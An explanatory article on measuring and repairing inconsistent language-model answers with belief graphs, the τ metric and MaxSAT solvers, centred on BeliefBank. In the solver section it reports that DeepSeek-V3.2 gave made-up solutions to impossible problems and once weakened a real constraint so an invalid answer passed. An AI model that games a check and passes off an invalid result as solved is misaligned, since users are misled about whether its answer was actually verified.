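# Belief graphs and constraint solving for consistent language model beliefs

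## What counts as a model's belief, and how inconsistency is measured

A large language model can answer "yes" to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Do birds have feet?", then answer "no" to "Does a sparrow have feet?" Since about 2021, researchers have built systems that find such conflicts and repair them from outside the model. These systems record the model's answers in a belief graph, a network of statements whose links show which statements follow from which and which exclude each other. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the truth values that break the least important conditions, then picks the answers to change. Most of these systems correct only their own final answers and leave the base model, the language model being checked, unchanged. Researchers also use "belief graph" for a different network, in which arrows run from an edited answer to every other answer that changes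 with it.

If a model's answers conflict, nobody can say which one it believes. Correcting one answer also doesn't reliably correct the others that depend on it. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) edited language models so that a wrong answer became right, then checked a statement that follows from the corrected one. For example, they tested whether a model that now accepted "A viper is a vertebrate" also accepted "A viper has a brain". The edits worked almost every time, but the answers that should have followed were right in only 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the editing method. Those models had about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

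Researchers wanted programs with orderly beliefs long before language models existed. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) trace this goal to John McCarthy's 1959 proposal that a program should store its beliefs as formal statements and reason about what follows from them. They also cite work on belief maintenance by Johan de Kleer and by Rina and Avi Dechter in the 1980s, the period of truth maintenance systems. The newer systems store ordinary English sentences instead of formal statements, and they get the truth values from a base model that is often wrong.

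### A working definition and some stricter ones

A statement is a declarative sentence that can be true or false, such as "a sparrow has feet". On the simplest definition, a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2023) adopts this definition and uses the term "belief" rather than "knowledge" because the answers may be false. A belief usually also has a confidence level. In BeliefBank, for example, each entry consists of a sentence, a label and a strength, such as "a poodle is a dog", "true" and 0.9.

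Stricter definitions require more than a single answer. In 2021 Kassner and colleagues also required a system to give the same answer when the question is reworded ("Are eagles birds?", "Is an eagle a type of bird?") and to answer correctly about what the statement implies ("Eagles lay eggs"), given whatever else it knows. Small models do poorly even on the first requirement. Hase and colleagues found that theirs gave matching answers to paraphrased questions 69.5% of the time on one set of questions about people and things, and 25.8% of the time on another.

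If a model says that a sparrow is a bird but denies that it has feet, its beliefs conflict under the working definition. Under the stricter definition, the model arguably doesn't believe that a sparrow is a bird, so researchers would find a missing belief instead of the conflict they wanted to measure. The looser working definition is therefore more convenient for measuring inconsistency, and it is the one that constraint-solving systems need.

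In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) instead ask how well a belief holds up against everything else the model has not rejected. Suppose a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The model looks equally sure of both beliefs when asked about each city separately, but its belief that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile.

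### The dispute over whether models have beliefs at all

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds the most permissive view, which Hase and colleagues cite to defend their title question. He says even a thermostat has beliefs, because a belief is just a state that carries information, separate from any state that motivates. He argues that we can call a raccoon's inner state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead, but anyone who uses that state to predict the raccoon's behaviour will reason exactly as people reason about beliefs. The philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak add conditions for having beliefs, including responding to new information and showing some logical consistency. Hase and colleagues reply that these properties come in degrees, and that a strict standard would exclude many things people sincerely say they believe.

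*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the best-known objection to saying that models have beliefs. A bare language model, with no chat program around it, only predicts sequences of words. Some of those sequences have the form of a statement, but that form has a special relation to truth only for the people who read it. Assigning a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan extends the point to models trained further on human ratings, but accepts talk of belief as shorthand, as when people say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park.

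Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the objection invalidly infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A network might likewise track which sentences are true because this improves its predictions. Whether any network does so is an empirical question, and they set four standards for counting an inner representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matter, and actual use in producing the output. Constraint-solving systems operate on a network's answers without examining its inner representations, so a perfect consistency score would be evidence about at most one of these standards.

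In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies having claimed that systems built on language models cannot have beliefs. The earlier argument was about the use of the word "belief", which ordinarily applies to creatures that can go and find things out. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water, as a person can by walking over and looking. The word fits better as a system gains image input, web access, the ability to run code, and eventually a body. By that measure, it suits the agents of 2026 better than the chatbots of 2022.

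Even if a network represents the world, its representations may not be beliefs. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. The standard for the internal states of a model trained only on text is how well they help predict that text, so a false picture of the world would be better than a true one if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues think that when human raters reward truthful answers in later training, truth becomes part of the standard for these states, and the states can become beliefs.

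That reply depends on what the raters in fact reward. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear, and to the extent that they are right, truth is at best one standard among several. Whether a model has beliefs matters because Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which no norm of coherence applies. The model's answers about the sparrow break such a norm if it has beliefs, and are otherwise only a nuisance for users.

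Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their answers. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They prompted the model in 16 different ways for each case, sometimes for a probability but mostly for a decision. From one group of answers they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and some of them shifted their decisions when the same choice appeared as a bet.

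This is good evidence that a strong model's answers about one uncertain question are consistent with one another. But all 16 prompts concern the same unknown, so the experiment does not show that answers about *different* facts are consistent. The inconsistency in the sparrow example is between answers about different facts.

### Entailment, contradiction and the rules built from them

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin". Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true, as with "John is traveling to Berlin" and "John is having lunch in Berlin". Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use these examples in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* to show how judgements depend on each other. Since being on the train entails traveling to Berlin, and traveling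 to Berlin contradicts having lunch there, being on the train must also contradict having lunch there. They tested a model for natural language inference, the task of saying whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. The model scored about 90% on the standard test, but in about 46% of the sentence triples where it predicted both the entailment and the contradiction, it failed to predict that the first sentence contradicts the third.

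A rule, or constraint, ties the truth values of statements together, such as "if X is a bird, X has feet". It usually has a weight, because most rules have exceptions. Every rule has a contrapositive, which swaps the two halves and negates both, so the rule above becomes "if X has no feet, X is not a bird". The two forms are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one is committed to the other. Mutual exclusivity means that at most one of several statements can be true, as with "X is a bird" and "X is a fish". BeliefBank expresses this as two rules that are contrapositives of each other, "if X is a bird, X is not a fish" and "if X is a fish, X is not a bird".

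### The τ metric

Li and colleagues call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and call predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule. An obvious measure of inconsistency is the share of all cases in which a rule breaks, which they write ρ. The trouble is that an "if … then" rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false. A model that seldom accepts any conditions will therefore seldom break a rule. Their second measure, τ (tau), counts only cases where the condition holds. BeliefBank applies it to individual rules:

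τ = (rules whose condition the model believes and whose conclusion it does not) ÷ (all rules whose condition the model believes)

Consistency is 1 − τ. The measured violation rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Li and colleagues tested the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. One model violated this rule in 18.6% of all sentence pairs, but in 60.3% of the pairs it had labeled contradictory in at least one direction.

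For example, a model might answer "yes" to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "no" to both "Does a sparrow have feet?" and "Is a sparrow a fish?". We can score these answers on three rules.

| Rule | Condition | Conclusion | Effect on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a sparrow is a bird, it has feet | believed | not believed | applicable, violated |
| If a sparrow is a bird, it is not a fish | believed | believed | applicable, satisfied |
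| If a sparrow is a fish, it is not a bird | not believed | not believed | not counted |

Two rules apply and the answers violate one of them, so τ is 1/2 and consistency is 50%. Changing the answer about feet to "yes" raises consistency to 100%.

The model can also score 100% by giving much worse answers. If it says that a sparrow is a fish, is not a bird and has no feet, all three answers are false, but only the third rule applies and the answers satisfy it. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) states, "Consistency is not the same as truth". If the model answers "no" to everything, no rule applies and τ is zero divided by zero. BeliefBank partly guards against wholesale denial with weaker rules that run backwards, such as from "X has a tail" to "X is a dog, or a cat, or …", listing the animals with tails. A model then breaks a rule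 if it says that X has a tail but denies that X is any of the listed animals.

The score also depends on how the rules are written. A model that calls a sparrow both a bird and a fish has made one mistake, but τ counts two violations because mutual exclusivity is written as two rules and the mistake breaks both. The direction in which a rule is tested matters even more. Hase and colleagues found that when their models accepted a fact, they answered the entailed question correctly 85.6% of the time. In the contrapositive test, when the models got the entailed question wrong, they rejected the original fact only 16.5% of the time. Both tests count much the same conflicting pairs, but these pairs make up a larger share of the wrong answers because there are far fewer wrong answers than accepted facts.

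Two limits remain. First, some rules are easy to satisfy by chance, which *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) corrects for in its probabilistic consistency tests. Second, τ covers only statements that somebody has put to the model. The base model that Kassner and colleagues studied in 2023 accepted both "spiders give live birth" and its negation, and the contradiction would not have been detected if the model had been asked only about the first.

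### How current models do

Newer models still give unreliable answers to simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test from Google researchers, has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants. It includes only questions that at least one of the models used for calibration had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right 16 times, four times on each variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every try, and the other half from answers that changed between runs. The changing answers are a problem for the working definition of belief, because a model may answer "yes" to a question on one run and "no"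 on another.

The exam measures how reliably a model answers variants of a task. The variants rename things or rearrange a picture, sometimes with a different right answer. None of them follows logically from another, so the result does not measure how often a current model affirms a rule but denies its consequence. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

Gu and Chen (2026) come closer to measuring logical consistency in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each, including contrapositives and double negations, and tested them in April 2026 on models that newer ones have since surpassed. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of the 350 questions. It scored 98.7% on passive-voice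 rewordings but 72.4% on contrapositives. The larger GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 86.6% of questions, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, did so for 96.9%. Unlike τ, this score requires every answer to be correct, so a model that was wrong in the same way on all five versions would fail that question.

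## Choosing which answers to change with a MaxSAT solver

A program that repairs a language model's answers should make them break as few rules as possible, but it should also avoid changing them, because they are its only evidence about the facts. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues combined these aims by treating each answer as one more rule. If the model says with confidence 0.9 that a poodle is a dog, the program adds the condition "a poodle is a dog", with a penalty of 0.9 for denying it. A rule such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" also carries a penalty. The program then looks for the truth values with the smallest total penalty, which may require changing some answers from true to false (or the reverse), breaking some rules, or both. Computer scientists call this problem weighted MaxSAT, short for "maximum satisfiability".

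### Answers and rules as clauses

MaxSAT solvers work on clauses. A clause is a list of statements, possibly negated, joined by "or", and it holds if at least one of them is true. The answer about the poodle is already a clause with a single item, but rules have to be converted. "If A then B" fails only when A is true and B is false, so it is equivalent to the clause "not A, or B". Rules with several conditions convert the same way, so "if A and B, then C" becomes "not A, or not B, or C".

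*Algorithms for Maximum Satisfiability with Applications to AI* (Bacchus and Järvisalo, 2016) distinguishes hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, from soft clauses, which a solution may break for a penalty equal to their weight. Answers and most rules are soft. REFLEX, a system from Kassner and colleagues (2023), has a hard clause requiring at least one option in a multiple-choice question to be true. It also has soft clauses that link each statement to its negation, since the model may accept both, as it did with "spiders give live birth". If S is that statement and N is its negation, the clauses are "S, or N" and "not S, or not N", which are both satisfied only when exactly one of the two statements is true.

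### A worked example

Suppose a model gives these answers:

- A, "a sparrow is a bird": true, with confidence 0.9
- B, "a sparrow has feet": false, with confidence 0.6
- C, "a sparrow is a fish": true, with confidence 0.55

The rule "if A then B" has weight 0.8. Two more rules, "if A then not C" and "if C then not A", make birds and fish mutually exclusive, and each has weight 1.0. They are contrapositives, so both become the clause "not A, or not C", and violating it adds a penalty of 2.0.

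Three statements allow eight combinations of truth values, or assignments. The top row holds the model's own answers.

| A (bird) | B (feet) | C (fish) | Cost of flipped answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 0 | 0.8 + 2.0 | 2.80 |
| true | true | true | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| true | false | false | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1.35 |
| true | true | false | 0.6 + 0.55 | 0 | 1.15 |
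| false | false | true | 0.9 | 0 | **0.90** |
| false | true | true | 0.9 + 0.6 | 0 | 1.50 |
| false | false | false | 0.9 + 0.55 | 0 | 1.45 |
| false | true | false | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.55 | 0 | 2.05 |

The repair with the lowest total penalty, 0.90, flips only A. The resulting beliefs are 100% consistent, but three are false, and they describe the sparrow as a fish without feet. The correct repair flips B and C instead. It also satisfies every rule, but has a higher penalty of 1.15.

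Denying that the sparrow is a bird is the wrong repair, but it has a low penalty because it removes every conflict by changing only one answer. Raising the rules' weights cannot help, since neither repair breaks any rule.

Lowering the weight of "if A then B" below 0.35 would help a little. The solver would then keep A, flip C and leave B false, which makes two of the three beliefs right but reduces consistency to 50%. In REFLEX, a rule's weight depends on the model's confidence in it, so this outcome means the solver has rejected the rule. That is sometimes correct, because the model also produces bad rules.

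The result also depends on how much weight the answers get relative to the rules. BeliefBank multiplies every confidence by a constant, which Kassner and colleagues tuned on separate data. In the sparrow example, no constant produces the correct repair. Below about 2.3, the solver makes the sparrow a fish without feet. Between 2.3 and 3.6, it makes the sparrow a bird without feet, and above 3.6 it keeps the original answers.

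### The cheapest repair as the most probable one

MaxSAT is usually defined as maximising the total weight of satisfied clauses, which is equivalent to minimising the total weight of violated ones. The weights in the example add up to 4.85, so if the violated clauses in an assignment have a total weight of 0.90, the satisfied ones have a total weight of 3.95.

The problem also has a probabilistic reading. Kassner and colleagues define a belief graph as a factor graph, a probability model that multiplies scores for single statements and for groups of linked statements. Each answer or rule contributes a score of 1 if the assignment respects it and e^(−weight) if not. Multiplying the scores adds the exponents:

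probability of an assignment ∝ e^(−total cost)

The assignment with the lowest total cost is therefore the most probable one. Finding it is the "most probable explanation" (MPE) problem, which researchers studied long before language models. *Using Weighted MAX-SAT Engines to Solve MPE* (Park, 2002) showed how to convert this problem into weighted MaxSAT. MaxSAT search methods then often found much better solutions than earlier local search methods designed for MPE.

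Sang, Beame and Kautz (2007), in *A Dynamic Approach to MPE and Weighted MAX-SAT*, showed how to convert between weighted MaxSAT and a version in which the weights belong to individual statements and all the clauses are hard. To get a MaxSAT problem, they turn each weighted statement into a one-item soft clause and give every original clause a weight at least as large as the sum of all the soft weights, so breaking an original clause can never raise the total score. To convert in the other direction, they add a switch to each soft clause. Turning the switch on adds the clause's weight to the score but requires the clause to hold. With all the switches off, no clause is required to hold, so a solution always exists.

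Applied to the table, the formula gives a probability of 24% to the assignment in which the sparrow is a fish without feet, and 19% to the correct repair. The four assignments in which C is false add up to 55%, so the sparrow is more likely not to be a fish, even though the single most probable assignment makes it one. A solver that returns only the assignment with the lowest total penalty doesn't show this. RC2, the solver in REFLEX, can also list assignments in order of penalty, which would show the close runner-up.

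It also shows that raw confidences make poor weights. A weight of 0.9 corresponds to odds of e^0.9, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 71% instead of 90%. Sang and colleagues derive the weight that matches a probability p as its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and the 2022 system ConCoRD also uses log-odds weights. On this scale, A weighs 2.20, B 0.41 and C 0.20. With the rule weights unchanged, the footless fish now has a penalty of 2.20 and the correct repair has the lowest penalty, 0.61, so two hesitant answers no longer outweigh one confident answer. However, an overconfident mistake becomes very hard to correct, because a wrong answer with confidence 0.99 weighs 4.6.

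### How solvers find the cheapest repair

Eight assignments are easy to list, but the number doubles with every new statement. REFLEX's graphs have more than 350 nodes per question on average, and 350 statements would allow about 10^105 assignments. Solvers avoid listing them all by looking for unsatisfiable cores, which are sets of clauses that cannot all be true.

In the sparrow example, "A", "C" and "not A, or not C" form a core. Every assignment breaks at least one of them, and the lightest weighs 0.55, so the clauses broken by any repair have a total weight of at least 0.55. The solver records this minimum and subtracts 0.55 from the weight of each clause in the core, which leaves A with 0.35, C with 0 and the exclusion clause with 1.45. It also adds a new clause, "A, or C", with weight 0.55, to penalize any assignment that breaks two clauses of the core.

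The remaining clauses contain another core: "A", "not B" and "not A, or B". A has the lowest remaining weight of the three, 0.35, so the lower bound on the total weight of violated clauses rises to 0.90. The solver subtracts 0.35 from each clause in the core and adds "A, or not B" with weight 0.35. All the remaining clauses now hold if the sparrow is a fish and has no feet. The search ends here, with a proof that every assignment violates clauses with a total weight of at least 0.90.

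This method, called MaxRes, is one of several in the optimising part of Z3, the Microsoft solver that BeliefBank uses. In *νZ*, Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein (2015) found that MaxRes generally did much better than a method that adds up penalties during the search and abandons an assignment once its total penalty exceeds that of the best one so far. Z3 accepts decimal weights, so confidences can be used directly as weights. According to Microsoft's *Arithmetical Optimization*, a soft constraint without a stated weight gets a weight of 1. A rule entered that way would outweigh any single answer whose confidence is below 1.

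RC2 is also core-guided. It repeatedly calls a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of clauses can all hold. When they cannot, RC2 extracts a core, relaxes it by allowing a limited number of its clauses to break, and tries again. RC2 is part of the Python toolkit PySAT and began as a demonstration of what the toolkit could do. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva report in *RC2* that the solver won both the weighted and the unweighted track of the 2018 MaxSAT Evaluation, a solver competition.

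No known method solves every MaxSAT problem quickly. Bacchus and Järvisalo explain that deciding whether at least k of the clauses can be true at the same time is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Fast approximation methods can guarantee a result within some fixed factor of the optimum, but none can get arbitrarily close on every problem unless P equals NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

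Many practical problems are far easier to solve than the worst case. SAT solvers could handle about 100 variables in the early 1990s and more than 10 million some 20 years later. In tests by Bjørner and colleagues, Z3 solved longest-path problems with about 300 clauses in under 0.05 seconds and those with about 3,000 clauses in 1 to 36 seconds, but timed out on those with about 30,000. Belief graphs with a few hundred nodes are small by this standard, although the difficulty also depends on how the clauses interact.

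An exact solver guarantees only that no other assignment has a lower total penalty. In the sparrow problem, it chose a wrong assignment because the weights and rules gave that assignment the lowest penalty.

### More evidence, and corrections that spread

In the original example, none of the other answers supports the belief that a sparrow is a bird. Suppose the model also gives an answer D, "a sparrow has feathers", as true with confidence 0.95, and there is a backward rule "if D then A" with weight 0.5. Denying A now adds a penalty of 0.5 for breaking this rule or 0.95 for flipping D. The repair that makes the sparrow a fish without feet therefore has a total penalty of at least 1.40. The correct repair still has a penalty of 1.15, which is now the lowest, so the repaired answers say that a sparrow is a bird and has feet and feathers. Any weight above 0.25, the difference between the two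 original penalties, would have been enough for the backward rule.

Backward rules can also cause errors when there are many of them. In BeliefBank, the base model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver flipped the answer to true. The system believed that rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules weakly suggested that anything with those properties might be a cat. Together they outweighed the strong rule that a rat is not a feline. MaxSAT adds up the weights of broken rules as though each rule were separate evidence, so an association expressed by several similar rules counts several times. The outcome then depends partly on how many rules somebody happened to write.

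A person can also intervene by clamping a statement, which means fixing its truth value. In the original example with three statements, without D, a person can clamp C to false by adding "not C" as a hard clause. This leaves only the four rows of the table where C is false, with costs of 1.35, 1.15, 1.45 and 2.05. The solver picks the row with cost 1.15, which is the correct repair, with A staying true and B changing to true. Telling the solver that a sparrow is not a fish therefore also corrects the answer about whether a sparrow has feet. Clamping any one of the three statements to its correct value is enough to repair the others.

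Clamping a statement corresponds to conditioning on evidence in probability. The most probable explanation problem is to find the most likely assignment given some known values, and a clamped statement is one of those values. A program can add a hard clause to RC2 and solve again without rebuilding the problem. In one example from the PySAT documentation, there are three soft clauses of weight 1, and the best solution violates soft clauses with a total weight of 1. After the program adds another hard clause, that total rises to 2.

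Kassner and colleagues tried something close to clamping in BeliefBank. After the system had answered the first 10% of the questions, a person corrected all the bad beliefs in its store, six on average. The solver then continued as before on the remaining questions. By the end, F1 (an accuracy measure that balances missed truths against false alarms) and consistency had each risen by 2 percentage points, on top of the direct gain from the corrections. Kassner and colleagues call the test preliminary, but it suggests that corrections can spread in a real belief store as they do in the sparrow example.

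Mistakes spread in the same way. If somebody wrongly clamps C to true, the assignment with the lowest penalty sets A, the claim that the sparrow is a bird, to false, even with the feathers and the backward rule in place. Its penalty is 1.40, compared with 2.60 for the best assignment that keeps A true.

### Language models that write the problem for the solver

In several systems from 2026, the language model instead translates a user's problem into formal constraints, and the solver finds the answer. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*. The model writes PySAT code, with requirements as hard clauses and preferences as weighted soft clauses, and RC2 solves the result. The researchers tested the system on 300 problems and counted a solution only if it met every requirement and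 was optimal. On scheduling problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0% both when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step, but 56% when it first planned the encoding and then wrote code for RC2. On problems that involved choosing the best collection of sets to cover a list of items, its score rose from 29% for direct answers to 82%.

RC2 guarantees an optimal solution only for the clauses that the model wrote. If the model leaves out a requirement, RC2 will solve a different problem from the intended one. An invented requirement can make a solvable problem look impossible, so a result of "no solution" alone doesn't show whether the translation is wrong or the original problem has no solution.

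In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) responded to such reports by giving the model a minimal unsatisfiable core of its own constraints, which is a conflicting set that becomes satisfiable if any one constraint is removed. To find one, the program removes constraints in turn and leaves each one out if the remainder still conflicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned made-up solutions to 11 of 14 impossible problems with only the solver's error message, and to 1 of 14 with the minimal core. In one case when it had only the error message, it weakened a real constraint until the solver accepted an invalid colouring of a network.

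Gemma 4 31B, the stronger model in Sarkar's tests, returned no made-up solutions with either kind of feedback. It also did better without a solver, correctly handling 98.7% of all 77 problems with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 89.6% using the solver with core feedback. Almost all of the gap came from work-scheduling problems, which the model struggled to translate for the solver. In this test, the solver's advantage was that it could prove that a solution was optimal or that none existed.

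Belief repair encodes the model's beliefs as soft clauses, so the solver can overrule them. In the systems of Orvalho and Sarkar, the facts come from the user, so the solver has no beliefs to flip. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) introduced Logitext, which lies somewhere in between. A content policy might ban messages that are both hateful and threatening. The model judges whether a message is hateful and whether it is threatening, and Z3 handles the logic that combines the judgements. To generate test messages, Z3 proposes a combination of judgements and the model tries to write a message that fits. If the model fails, Z3 rules out that combination and proposes another. Splitting the work this way helps most when a task requires many combinations. GPT-5 alone missed more than 99% of the valid combinations that Z3 could list.

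The results for classifying existing texts were mixed. In the larger of Oh and colleagues' runs, Logitext scored highest on seven of ten tasks from two established test sets. The researchers trace its failures mainly to the model misjudging individual conditions. Logitext has no confidence weights that would let other evidence overrule a misjudgement, so the error enters the formula, though it changes the verdict only if the rest of the formula depends on it.

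## BeliefBank: a stored memory of answers checked against hand-collected rules

Kassner and colleagues presented BeliefBank in November 2021. As far as they knew, nobody had combined a constraint solver with a language model in this way before. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to make models more consistent by training them further, which improved accuracy slightly or not at all. BeliefBank leaves the model unchanged and corrects a stored record of its answers. The closest precedent Kassner and colleagues cite is a 2013 method by Pujara and colleagues for building a consistent database from unreliable facts, each with a confidence score. In BeliefBank, the unreliable facts come from a language model.

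### How the system answers a stream of questions

BeliefBank's base model is Macaw, a question-answering model from the Allen Institute for AI. *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw* (Tafjord and Clark, 2021) describes its training, first on seven collections of questions and then on science questions with explanations. BeliefBank uses the smallest of Macaw's three sizes, which has 770 million parameters. This version got 57% of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions right, compared with 77% for the largest.

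A program scores Macaw's confidence in each possible answer by making Macaw produce that answer and multiplying the probabilities of its words or word pieces. The score depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Tafjord and Clark asked for the largest animal in the world, "whale" scored 0.007 and "elephant" 0.005, because the model could have given many other answers. When the question listed three options, "whale" scored 0.999. BeliefBank gives Macaw two options, "yes" and "no", and uses the score of the chosen one as the strength of the belief.

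The questions arrive in ten batches of equal size. For each batch, the full system goes through four steps:

1. It looks up three stored beliefs about the animal or plant in question and puts them in front of the question as context.
2. Macaw answers "yes" or "no" with a confidence.
3. The system adds the answer to the store.
4. The solver goes through all the answers so far, including those from earlier batches, and the system updates the store wherever the solver flips one.

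The store is empty at first, so Macaw answers the first batch without context. The solver works from Macaw's own answers each time, so it can undo an earlier flip when new answers shift the weight of evidence. But the system never asks Macaw an old question again, so an answer that Macaw gave because of misleading context stays as evidence unless the solver flips it.

Kassner and colleagues call the lookup in the first step feedback. When they asked Macaw whether a swallow has gills, it answered "yes", but it answered "no" when they put "Swallows are not fish" before the question. Macaw had supplied both pieces of information, but it did not connect them until they appeared together.

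The system uses the rules to choose the three beliefs. It finds the stored beliefs that would conflict with a "yes" or with a "no", and takes the three strongest conflicts overall. If the question is "Is a poodle an animal?", a "no" would conflict with the stored beliefs that a poodle is a dog and that it is a mammal, so both are good candidates. If the rules identify no relevant beliefs, the system picks a random belief about poodles instead. Kassner and colleagues also tested a simpler policy of always choosing three random beliefs about the same animal or plant.

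### Where the rules and the correct answers came from

The rules come from two public databases. ConceptNet stores everyday facts as triples, such as "dog, has a, tail", and WordNet is a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Kassner and colleagues chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", and avoided ambiguous words like "bat". They turned ConceptNet's triples about these concepts into rules ("if X is a dog, X has a tail") and removed the false ones by hand, which left 1,836. They also assumed that neighbours in the noun hierarchies exclude each other, as dogs and birds do. This gave 388 exclusive pairs, each written as two rules, bringing the total to 2,612.

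That total leaves out the weaker backward rules, which run from a property to the animals that have it. Later papers give different counts for the dataset. For example, *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) reports 4,060 rules for the released version.

All the forward and exclusion rules share one weight, and all the backward rules share another. Kassner and colleagues chose both weights by trying many values on 1,072 labelled facts about seven animals and plants and keeping those that gave the most accurate beliefs. They describe the system as working without training data, which is true of the language model, but the solver's settings depended on these labels.

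The test set has 12,525 facts about 85 other animals and plants. Each fact is a short sentence marked true or false. For each animal or plant, Kassner and colleagues labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied, then used the rules to work out the rest. For example, if a person marks "a swallow is a bird" as true, the rules can supply the labels for "a swallow has wings" (true) and "a swallow is a fish" (false). The researchers call the labels "silver" rather than gold because the rules have exceptions.

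The solver therefore enforces the same rules that produced most of the answer key. Once the basic facts about a swallow are right, applying the rules will tend to reproduce the remaining labels, whether or not they are true of swallows. If one rule were that birds can fly, the answer key would list "a penguin can fly" as true. A model that answered "no" would be marked wrong, and the solver would raise the score by changing that answer to "yes".

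The test is not completely circular, because the solver works from Macaw's answers and never uses the labels that people wrote. If too many of those answers are wrong, the rules spread the errors, as in the example of the sparrow that became a fish. The test measures how well a solver can rebuild a set of facts from a noisy copy when its rules are known to fit those facts. It is much weaker evidence of how well a solver would do on subjects where the rules are incomplete or partly wrong.

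The consistency score has a similar problem, because it counts the rule violations that the solver minimises. A high score is a sign that the solver works, and Kassner and colleagues interpret it that way. The accuracy score is more informative, even though its labels come partly from the rules.

### Results

Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy with F1 because far more of the statements are false than true. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true statements that get a "yes". They scored the whole store after every batch.

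| System | F1, first batch | F1, last batch | Consistency, first batch | Consistency, last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Random feedback on the same animal or plant | 69.2 | 77.8 | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| Relevant feedback | 69.2 | 79.5 | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 72.4 | 86.6 | 98.8% | 97.0% |

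The solver raised F1 by only 3 points after the first batch but by more than 16 after the last. When only a tenth of the questions have been answered, the store holds few beliefs about any one animal, so most rules don't link any two stored beliefs. Consistency was nearly perfect from the beginning, so the later improvement in accuracy came from having more evidence about which beliefs to change in each conflict.

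Feedback with randomly chosen beliefs raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. Macaw answered more questions correctly, but it broke the rules just as often relative to its beliefs. Choosing the beliefs by relevance added less than another 2 points of F1 but almost 9 points of consistency, as one would expect from showing the model the beliefs its answer might contradict.

Adding feedback to the solver mostly makes the system improve sooner. After four batches, the system with both had an F1 of 82.1, compared with 78.3 for the solver alone. By the last batch, the gap had shrunk to 0.8 points, because the solver could make most of the same corrections once it had the complete set of answers.

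Kassner and colleagues also collected Macaw's uncorrected answers to every question, then asked every question again with the most relevant of the other answers as context. Each question could now draw on the answers to all the others, but F1 was 74.5, well below the 79.5 from giving relevant feedback batch by batch. The batch version did better because most of its context consisted of answers that Macaw had already given with the help of feedback, which are more accurate than its unaided answers.

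F1 rose by 2 points when a person corrected about six early beliefs, which is more than feedback raised the solver's final score. A few reliable early facts seem to help more than a larger number of doubtful reminders.

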